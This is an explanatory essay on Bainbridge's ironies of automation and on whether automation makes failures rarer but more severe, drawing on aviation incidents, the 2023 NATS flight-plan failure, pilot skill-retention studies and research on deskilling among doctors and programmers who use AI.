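# The ironies of automation, and whether automated systems fail more rarely but more severely

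## What it means for failures to become rarer but more severe

The ironies of automation are the problems that arise when a machine takes over most of a person's job and leaves the person to handle whatever the machine cannot. A reliable machine removes most everyday failures. Since about 1980, researchers who study cockpits and control rooms have suspected that it can also make the remaining failures worse, partly because the people who must step in have had so little to do until then. People usually summarize this worry by saying that failures become rarer but more severe.

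One British air traffic system has produced both minor and severe failures. NATS, which controls en-route traffic over the United Kingdom, runs a program called FPRSA-R that converts airlines' flight plans into a format its controllers' computers can read. In a busy hour the program converts about 800 plans. It rejects a few, and staff at the control centre in Swanwick correct those by hand. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, puts the capacity for manual entry at about 60 plans an hour across seven terminals. At that rate, a rejected plan takes one person about seven minutes to correct, and passengers don't notice.

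At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two navigation points on the route, Devil's Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France, shared the code DVL. While searching for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, the program matched Deauville to the entry for Devil's Lake, and so placed the flight's exit from the UK long before its arrival there. It then shut down, as its designers intended, to keep bad data away from controllers. A standby computer took over, ran the same software on the same plan, and also shut down. This all took less than 20 seconds.

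From then on the seven terminals had to do all the work. NATS cut the permitted traffic in steps, down to 30 flights an hour by early afternoon, and the program did not start converting plans again until 14:27. In a preliminary report a week later, NATS (2023) said there were probably more than 1,500 cancellations that day. The CAA's panel estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 people and cost between £75 million and £100 million in total. According to the final report by NATS, the program had processed more than 15 million plans since it entered service in 2018 and had caused no delays before that morning.

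### The terms

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it in nearly the same way. The term covers more than autopilots. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA paper that set out many of the questions in this field, Wiener and Curry (1980) pointed out that a cockpit alarm is also automation because it does some of the crew's watching for them.

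Most automated systems have a human backup. The operator, such as a pilot, a control-room worker or the user of an AI agent, is expected to notice when the automation fails and take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), whose title gave the field its name, examines what is wrong with this arrangement. The human backup at the Swanwick air traffic control centre corrected the occasional rejected flight plan, as NATS had planned. These corrections came to less than a tenth of the program's output in a busy hour. NATS estimated that covering 80% of the output by hand would take about 200 more staff through the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year. The CAA's panel accepted that neither safety nor cost justified an expansion on that scale. A human backup can therefore handle frequent failures well and still be far too small for a rare one.

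Handover is the moment when control passes from the automation to the operator. At Swanwick an alarm signalled it, and the controllers' computers still held four hours of flight data. The data went stale as flights changed their routes and times, but it gave the staff time to reduce traffic in an orderly way. Aircrews may get neither the warning nor the time. Wiener and Curry described a Pan American Boeing 707 whose autopilot disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic without the crew noticing. The aircraft went into a steep spiral and lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it.

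Frequency is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a flight, a mile or a task, and severity is how much harm one failure does. Either can change without the other, and some newer work on AI measures them separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, treats the consistency of an agent's behaviour as one dimension of reliability and a limit on the severity of its failures as another.

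How severe a failure is depends on which harm is measured. The Swanwick failure in August 2023 had zero severity in injuries, since NATS found no safety incident that resulted from it, but its severity in money or ruined journeys was very large. This was partly because the designers preferred a program that stops altogether to one that might pass a wrong route to a controller. NATS ranks its engineering events both by risk to safety and by minutes of delay. In the first ten months of 2023, only two events caused delays that its customers could see, the August failure and a network fault in June that caused 12,395 minutes of delay.

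A distribution of harm has a heavy tail when a few very large events make up much of the total. A good record may then be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. On 27 August 2023, the average delay cost of running a flight plan through FPRSA-R, calculated over five years and millions of plans, would have been zero. Including the next day raises it to roughly £5 to £7 a plan.

### Three claims in one phrase

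People who say that automation makes failures rarer but more severe may mean any of these:

- The severe share rises. Of the failures that still happen, a larger fraction is severe.
- Severe failures become more numerous. There are more of them than there were before automation.
- Total harm rises. All failures together, small and severe, do more damage than they used to.

A rise in the share of failures that are severe can be good news. It happens whenever a machine prevents a larger proportion of small failures than of severe ones, even if it prevents many of both. The other two claims would be bad news, but neither implies the other.

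Suppose that before automation, a system has 1,000 small failures a year that each cause 1 unit of damage, and 10 severe failures that each cause 100 units. Each type causes 1,000 units of damage a year, for a total of 2,000, or about 2 per failure. Then suppose automation prevents 95% of the small failures and half of the severe ones.

In outcome A, the costs per failure don't change. Outcome B has the same number of failures as outcome A, but each severe one now costs 1,000, perhaps because the operators are out of practice and slow to contain it. In outcome C, each severe failure costs the same as before, but the number of severe failures increases slightly.

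| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small failures a year (cost 1 each) | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Severe failures a year | 10 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Cost of each severe failure | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Severe share | 1% | 9% | 9% | 19% |
| Mean cost per failure | 2 | 10 | 92 | 20 |
| Total harm | 2,000 | 550 | 5,050 | 1,250 |

Outcome A is a large improvement, with total harm down by almost three quarters and half as many severe failures. Yet the share of failures that are severe is nine times as high, and the average failure does five times as much harm, so a person who looked only at the failures that still occur might conclude that automation had made things worse. Of the three claims, only the one about the severe share is true here.

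In outcome B, total harm is two and a half times what it was before automation, although severe failures are half as common. The claims about total harm and the severe share are true, and the claim about numbers is false. Automation reduces total harm if a severe failure causes less than 390 units of harm, and increases it if a severe failure causes more.

In outcome C, severe failures have become more numerous but total harm has still fallen, because the 950 small failures that no longer happen did more harm than the two extra severe ones do. At 100 units each, it would take 20 severe failures a year to push the total above its old level.

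"Rarer but more severe" describes both A and B. In both, failures fall from 1,010 a year to 55. Those in A are more severe only in the sense that the average failure costs more. In B, each severe failure is also ten times as bad. A count of small and severe failures would be the same for both outcomes, so nobody could tell the success (A) from the disaster (B) without knowing what the five severe failures cost. If the costs have a heavy tail, five failures may be too few to estimate how much severe failures cost on average.

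Adding up losses in this way also assumes that a thousand losses of 1 unit are as bad as a single loss of 1,000, but the single loss is often worse. An airline can absorb a thousand late departures over a year much more easily than the same total delay in one morning, and some losses, above all deaths, cannot be undone. The remedy is to give severe failures more weight, which in the example means moving from A towards B, rather than to go back to counting failures.

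### How much people use the system

The example assumes that people use the system as much after automation as before, but use usually grows because automation tends to make a service cheaper or easier to expand. Suppose use quadruples under outcome A. Each unit of use is still far safer than it was before automation, but a year now brings 200 small failures and 20 severe ones, for a total harm of 2,200. That is twice as many severe failures as before automation, and more total harm, even though no machine or operator performs worse.

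Around 1990, aviation's accident rate had stopped falling while traffic kept growing. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reported a forecast that a constant rate per flight would eventually mean 25 to 30 lost airliners a year. Passengers, he added, respond to the accidents they hear about and hardly at all to rates. The rate per unit of use is the better measure of whether automation itself does harm, because it leaves out growth that might have come anyway, but a regulator preparing for next year's accidents needs the yearly count.

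People who express this worry make different claims, and sometimes a single author makes more than one. Earl Wiener, a psychologist at the University of Miami, did more than anyone to put the worry into words. His 1989 abstract *Reflections on Human Error* has automation leading to "fewer, but more critical errors", which fits both outcome A and outcome B. Four years later he wrote that computer-controlled flight "may invite large blunders" while it eliminates small errors, which suggests that severe failures become more numerous. The nineteenth maxim in Aviation Week's *Wiener's Laws*, that digital devices create "opportunities for large errors", suggests the same. None of these statements implies that total harm rises, and Wiener called the idea a hypothesis.

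AI developers now consider this question about their own products. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released (roughly, the one that most dependably acts as its makers intend). It was also more capable than any earlier model and used more autonomously. The model's system card, as quoted in *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card*, nevertheless concludes that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model so far. This conclusion is closest to the claim about total harm. It is based on what the model can do and how people use it, and does not imply that the model fails more often.

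Automation might make the remaining failures worse in several ways. Wiener and Curry were already asking in 1980 about fading skill, complacency and the failures that people miss in reliable equipment. Other proposed mechanisms are operators misreading what the automation is doing, everyday practice gradually moving closer to the limit of safe operation, and defects that many copies of a system share, like the one that stopped both computers at Swanwick. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, argue that safety management itself can contribute, because after years of near-zero incident counts an organisation can come to believe that nothing large will happen to it.

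## Bainbridge's argument: why automation makes the human operator matter more

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied how people run industrial plants. She presented *Ironies of Automation* at a conference in Baden-Baden in September 1982, and the engineering journal Automatica published it a year later as a five-page "Brief Paper". At the time, many people in industry called for removing operators from the control room altogether. Strauch, an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, recalls in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) that these calls followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators attributed partly to operator errors.

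Most of Bainbridge's examples come from process industries such as chemicals and steel, and a few come from cockpits. Designers automate only part of a plant's operation. They may automate normal running and shutdown, for instance, but leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. She is mainly concerned with plants that a computer controls until conditions become abnormal and a person has to take over.

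Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect, and a paradox as a statement that seems absurd but may be well founded. Her first paradox, borrowed from a 1975 conference paper, is that an automated system remains a system of people and machines, because people must still supervise, adjust, maintain and improve it. The resulting irony is that the more advanced the control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

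### What the designer leaves behind

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate them. Bainbridge sees two ironies in this attitude. One is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She had no figures for this. People who had collected them were reluctant to publish because some kinds of error are easier to report than others and experts disagree about where an error began. The flight-plan failure at Swanwick fits her point, since the fault was in the program's logic and no operator had made a mistake.

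The other irony is that the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These can be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". No one selected them to suit people's abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The remaining tasks are to watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

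### Taking over

An operator who takes over needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to work out what is wrong with it. Bainbridge expected automation to erode both.

Experienced operators move a process to a new level with very few adjustments, and the output rises or falls smoothly to its target. Beginners overshoot, correct, and overshoot the other way, because they are worse at judging how large each adjustment should be and when to make it. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades with disuse, so that a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Such an operator has to wait for the result of each action before making the next. If the output then swings about, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too big. When an operator has to take over from the automation, something has probably already gone wrong and the process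 needs unusual handling, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

Strauch describes a cruise ship accident that resembles this. The captain and his deputy had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automatic navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they widened its steering limits, which silenced the alarms and made the turns worse. They then left the bridge. The second mate switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, but his corrections made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The case is better evidence about missing information than about faded skill, since the mate did not know what settings the others had chosen.

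Knowledge has a similar weakness, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that her readers passed an exam in and have not thought about since. People also learn how a plant behaves only by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is no substitute for practice. She reports a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants, who used to run them by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, a plant's record in its first years of automation may be better than it can sustain once those operators leave. Researchers have since measured how quickly such skills fade, and their results give her prediction mixed support.

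Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs a current picture of what the plant is doing. This picture consists of predictions and decisions the operator has already made and can use in the next few steps, not just remembered readings. Manual operators built it up by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm has no such picture, and has to act on minimal information or take time to check the plant's state.

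If a plant can be left alone for several minutes while the operator thinks, the operator can shut it down manually. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

### Watching a machine that decides better

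Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an automatic alarm to detect problems, and someone must notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling a supervisor doesn't solve it either, because the supervisor may be just as out of practice.

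An alarm does not ensure that operators diagnose a fault correctly. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached the control centre in Edmonton, Canada, almost at once, according to Strauch. For more than 17 hours, the operators thought the alarms indicated a harmless break in the flow of oil. They twice ran the pumps to close the break, which pushed more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in agreed with their diagnosis. The spill exceeded 800,000 gallons and cost over $1 billion to clean up.

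Asking a person to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better raises a deeper difficulty. The operator has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which is not obvious in a batch process, where temperatures and pressures should follow a set path, so a reading that is right now may be wrong in an hour. If engineers can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot rework the decision in real time and can only judge whether it seems acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions, that judgement is a poor guide to which of them to accept. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

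This argument applies to checking how a computer reached a decision, and is much weaker where the result is easy to see. A pilot can read the airspeed without reproducing the calculations of the autothrottle, which controls engine power. In February 2009, the crew of a Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam had selected 144 knots, but the autothrottle malfunctioned and the speed fell to 107 knots before anyone reacted effectively. The crew could have checked the airspeed but did not do so in time, and nine people died.

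Automation can hide a developing fault from the operator. A controller holds a variable steady, so when a fault begins to push the variable away from its target, the controller counteracts the change. The reading stays normal while the correction needed to keep it there grows. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control. The operator then learns of the fault late, with no margin left. She wanted the automation to monitor the variables for unusual movement as well as correct it.

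A Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to San Francisco nearly crashed this way. One of its four engines lost power at 41,000 feet, and the aircraft began to pull to one side. According to Strauch, the autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit. The aircraft then fell into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control only seconds before it would have hit the sea.

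For the same reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Engineers often praised people for degrading gracefully, which means getting gradually worse under strain instead of stopping suddenly. She thought this was a bad quality to build into a machine that somebody has to monitor. Wiener and Curry had already complained that autopilots failed too gracefully, as in the Pan American dive over the Atlantic. They also cited an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that descended slowly into the Everglades near Miami in December 1972. Its crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice the autopilot disengage. The cockpit recorder picked up an altitude chime, so making a failure obvious takes more than adding a signal.

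Failing obviously also has a drawback. The program at Swanwick failed obviously by stopping, which caused the disruption. Bainbridge similarly accepted less efficiency when she wrote that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow.

### The final irony

Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice at controlling and thinking about the plant. Reliable automation takes that practice away. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

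Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on those same people "to provide intelligence". Her practical suggestions, such as a short period of manual control in every shift, have since been tested.

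The final irony also makes training hard to budget for, because the need is greatest where managers see the least sign of it. Strauch points out that training earns no revenue, so companies have little reason to do more than regulators require. He cites a 2013 Federal Aviation Administration review that found many pilots learned to use their automation on ordinary flights, without supervision.

### What the paper does not claim

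Bainbridge argues that an operator who must take over from automation is less likely to do it well. This claim is about what happens after a failure, so its effect on accidents depends on how many failures still occur. She does not say that severe failures become more numerous or a larger share of the total, or that total harm rises. She gives no accident statistics and describes no accidents.

Suppose operators of a manual plant face 1,000 faults a year and mishandle 1% of them, causing 10 accidents. Automation then deals with all but 50 of the faults. If the operators, now out of practice, mishandle 10% of those, accidents fall to 5 a year, but if they mishandle 30%, accidents rise to 15. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect the percentage to rise, but she doesn't show by how much.

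Some of the research Bainbridge cites suggests that automation can also help the operator. One study found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots reported planning more during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think.

The claims about severity came from other writers. Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, wrote that automation creates opportunities for "new and more serious forms of human error". Strauch proposes as a new irony that interactions between operators and automation can make minor anomalies severe. His examples are two airliners that hit mountains, near Kathmandu and near Cali in Colombia, while their crews were trying to sort out a route in the flight computer. He thinks crews of less automated aircraft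 would probably have caught the original errors. This is plausible, but we can't tell from two crashes how often the same equipment kept other crews away from mountains, and Strauch himself credits modern displays and terrain warnings with preventing many such accidents.

### Three decades and more of reception

Strauch found that about 1,800 scholarly works had cited Bainbridge by November 2016, more than three times as many as had cited Wiener and Curry. He concludes that her ironies remain unresolved, although the systems have become safer. Around 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year. When he wrote, the most recent fatal ones had been in 2009 and 2013. He attributes the improvement to better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. So the weakness she described can persist while accidents become rare, as in the first version of the example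 above. The accidents he discusses, several of which he helped investigate, show that her mechanisms occur. But he chose them because they fit, so we can't tell from them how common the mechanisms are.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) admit the same limit in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, a review that relies on published cases. They found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies remained. They also added a new irony from cloud computing, where cheap computing power lets developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems.

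Speed makes some of the problems worse. Baxter and Cartlidge (2013), in *Flying by the seat of their pants*, applied Bainbridge's argument to high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. A person needs at least 150 milliseconds to respond to a simple signal, and a trade could take as little as 10 microseconds, so some 15,000 trades could happen before anyone reacts. In August 2012 new software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in the 45 minutes it took staff to stop it. Baxter and Cartlidge still think the ironies can be overcome, though the means depend on a system's size, complexity and speed. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices steadied after an exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. This is close to Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap,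 but it would not work for an aircraft in flight. Strauch is less hopeful. He expects the public to insist on a human operator, and the ironies to remain, as long as no one can promise a system without unforeseen faults.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) give the most critical of these readings in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They define an irony as a solution that expands a problem instead of solving it and attribute this definition to Bainbridge, but hers requires only that the result be the opposite of what one might expect. The difference matters because automation can make the operator's task harder and still make the plant safer.

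They also say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the "substitution principle", the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task and leave everything else unchanged. But she came close when she rejected the practice of assigning people and machines the tasks each does best, because it ignores how they work together.

Hollnagel and Dekker mainly criticize the discipline of human factors as a whole, which they say treats variation in how people work as a defect to remove through training, procedures, design and automation. They think this variation keeps imperfect designs working. In one hospital study they cite, technicians had to label the channels and rearrange the display of a new monitoring system before every heart operation, because otherwise the surgical team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Such examples show that improvisation can rescue a poor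 design, but not how often it does so, and the second mate on the cruise ship was also improvising.

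## How unused skills fade

Bainbridge expected automation to erode both manual skill and knowledge. Pilots have since turned out to keep their manual skill much better than their ability to think through a problem.

Researchers who study flying distinguish hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls) from cognitive skills. Cognitive skills include recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental calculations and recognizing that something is abnormal. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a test of how long each kind lasts. They trained two groups in an aircraft simulator, one for twice as long as the other, and tested both again after four months without flying. Both groups had forgotten enough of the procedures to matter in practice. Their control of the aircraft had slipped on only some measures, and never by enough to matter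 in flight.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) concludes that people need to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but must practise cognitive skills often, however well they first learned them. US rules follow the same pattern. A pilot who has not flown for almost two years can still fly without passengers in good visibility, but may not fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

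Feedback probably explains part of the difference. A pilot holding an altitude by hand can see each error on the altimeter and correct it, even if clumsily, but one who forgets to set the next course may see nothing wrong until the aircraft is in the wrong place.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots fly regularly, but with automation they mostly watch. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (climbing away instead of landing) at Memphis, an airport most of them didn't know. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

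The pilots flew with three levels of automation. In the autoflight condition, the autopilot and autothrottle flew the aircraft. In the manual condition, pilots steered by hand but kept the autothrottle and followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. In the raw data condition, they had no autopilot or flight director and worked from the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying on raw data during ordinary flights. The table gives the share of assignments that pilots missed during the arrival.

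| Error during arrival | Autoflight | Manual | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Speed wrong by more than 10 knots | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude wrong by more than 300 feet | 2% | 10% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though with 48 assignments per cell the study could easily have missed a moderate one. On the approach, flying on raw data, one pilot strayed from the runway's centre line and two from the glide path. They quickly noticed and broke off the landing. Missed approaches, the busiest phase, went less well. Pilots missed 38% of speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 6% in the other. (The paper's table has the higher figure under raw data, but its text has it under the manual condition.)

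Navigation was much worse. A 747's flight management computer normally stores the whole route and follows it. The researchers had the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Four pilots missed descents that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made none of these errors. Since the pilots could still work the equipment, Casner and colleagues concluded that they struggled to check the chart, judge where they were and decide what came next.

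Three hidden instrument failures were the closest the study came to an emergency. Without telling the pilots, the researchers disabled the system that warns of instrument faults. They then introduced errors in the pilot's own altimeter and, separately, in the heading indicator. Finally, they blocked the pitot-static system, which measures air pressure, so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

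| Share of the 16 pilots who | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |
| Diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault. During the altimeter and heading faults, another instrument in the cockpit showed the correct reading, but about a third of the pilots did not look at it. During the airspeed fault, no instrument showed the correct speed, and 15 pilots followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had four to 13. False airspeed readings also preceded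 the crash of Air France 447 in 2009, whose copilots had not trained to handle that fault at high altitude.

These results show that experienced pilots can struggle with a rare fault, but not that automation is the reason. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept in practice. They therefore could not measure how much more often an out-of-practice crew mishandles a fault, a figure that Bainbridge's argument also lacks. The usual practice may not help much. The seven pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in airline training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, whereas Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies.

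About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20.0% of the time on autoflight, 11.7% in the manual condition and 6.9% on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76), but were no worse at holding course, speed and altitude. Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they use the time freed by automation to follow the flight, and lose them if they let their minds drift. But some pilots may be less attentive and less able in any aircraft, and a correlation among 16 people can't rule that out.

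Casner and colleagues found that pilots who rely on an autopilot keep most of their hand-flying skill, contrary to the usual story, but lose more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as recognizing an instrument failure. This is a problem in rare failures, because an operator who takes over usually has to work out what has failed before manual skill is of much use.

Other studies are less reassuring about manual skill. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot's certificate. *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience* (Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, 2010) compared airline pilots' hand-flying with how much they had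 flown recently. Casner and colleagues cite this work as evidence of "rustiness", with some decline but few errors that would matter in operation.

*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand on raw data. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills". This need not contradict Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors above a threshold, such as 10 knots or 300 feet. A pilot could fly much less smoothly than before and still get a perfect score. It is also hard to separate automation from other causes of lost practice. Long-haul crews, whose skills prompted the 2016 study, make only a few flights a month, so they would get few landings even without an autopilot. Both this study and Gillen's tested ordinary flying, with no fault to diagnose.

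### Doctors who routinely use AI

The most discussed evidence involving AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The tool was then on some days and off on others, so the researchers could examine how the same doctors performed without it.

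In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

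*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review, collects the published objections. One is that two other measures, adenomas per patient and advanced adenomas per patient, did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result. Advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per patient, but they are so rare that the study could not have reliably detected a fall of a fifth.

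A better objection is that the clinics' work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre España, 2025). The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they could not rule out hurried examinations.

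Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. This was lower than their unaided rate before they started using AI, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would explain this at least as well as a loss of skill.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. They say this to play down other causes of change over time, but it counts equally against a rapid loss of skill through AI. Their explanation is that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Such a lapse of effort might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

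Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a lasting loss of skill by removing the AI after doctors had used it. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between doctors, the researchers could not distinguish this last rate from the rate before AI.

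For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%. A modest loss is therefore possible, but one as large as in Poland looks unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when the researchers measured their unaided work. The results may also differ for other reasons. Only the Polish study counted small adenomas, and the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The phases also came in a fixed order, so the less experienced doctors' normal improvement could have hidden a loss.

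Both studies measured ordinary work. The doctors could see whether the AI was on, and they had always searched the bowel without it before it was introduced. Neither study tested what happens when the AI fails without warning during an examination.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a stronger design, in which teams receive a checking tool in random order while researchers track their unaided performance. Comparing teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it would help distinguish lost skill from changes in effort, patients or general conditions over time. A second randomized trial could then test whether extra training to replace the lost practice prevents the decline.

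### Skills that never form

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill the learner once had. Such a loss is visible because earlier assessments showed competence, and in principle the remedy is to restore the missing practice. Someone who never acquired the skill, by contrast, has no earlier results for comparison and has to learn it from the beginning.

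A before-and-after test can miss this second problem, because a learner may improve with AI but less than they would have alone. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore defines a "skilling effect" as the difference between people's unaided decisions after a period of AI help and the decisions they would have made had they never had that help. A negative effect can mean that an expert has lost skill or that a beginner has learned more slowly.

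The pilots in the 747 study had all learned to fly on basic instruments before they came to depend on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if future pilots get less of that training. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of operators.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) describe a randomized experiment on learning a new skill, which they ran as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the other half had only the instructions and web search. After up to 35 minutes on the tasks, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

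The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), a skill that a person needs to back up an AI programmer. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more about debugging because they had more errors to fix, a median of three each compared with one in the AI group.

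Within the AI group, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four others who kept asking it to find or fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts scored 65%, and the two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. These groups are small, and the participants chose their own approach, so the higher scorers may have been better programmers to begin with.

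The experiment lasted about an hour, and nobody's job depended on learning Trio. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents that do the coding with hardly any human involvement. The quiz tested fault-finding in calm conditions straight after the lesson, which are very different from the conditions in an emergency.

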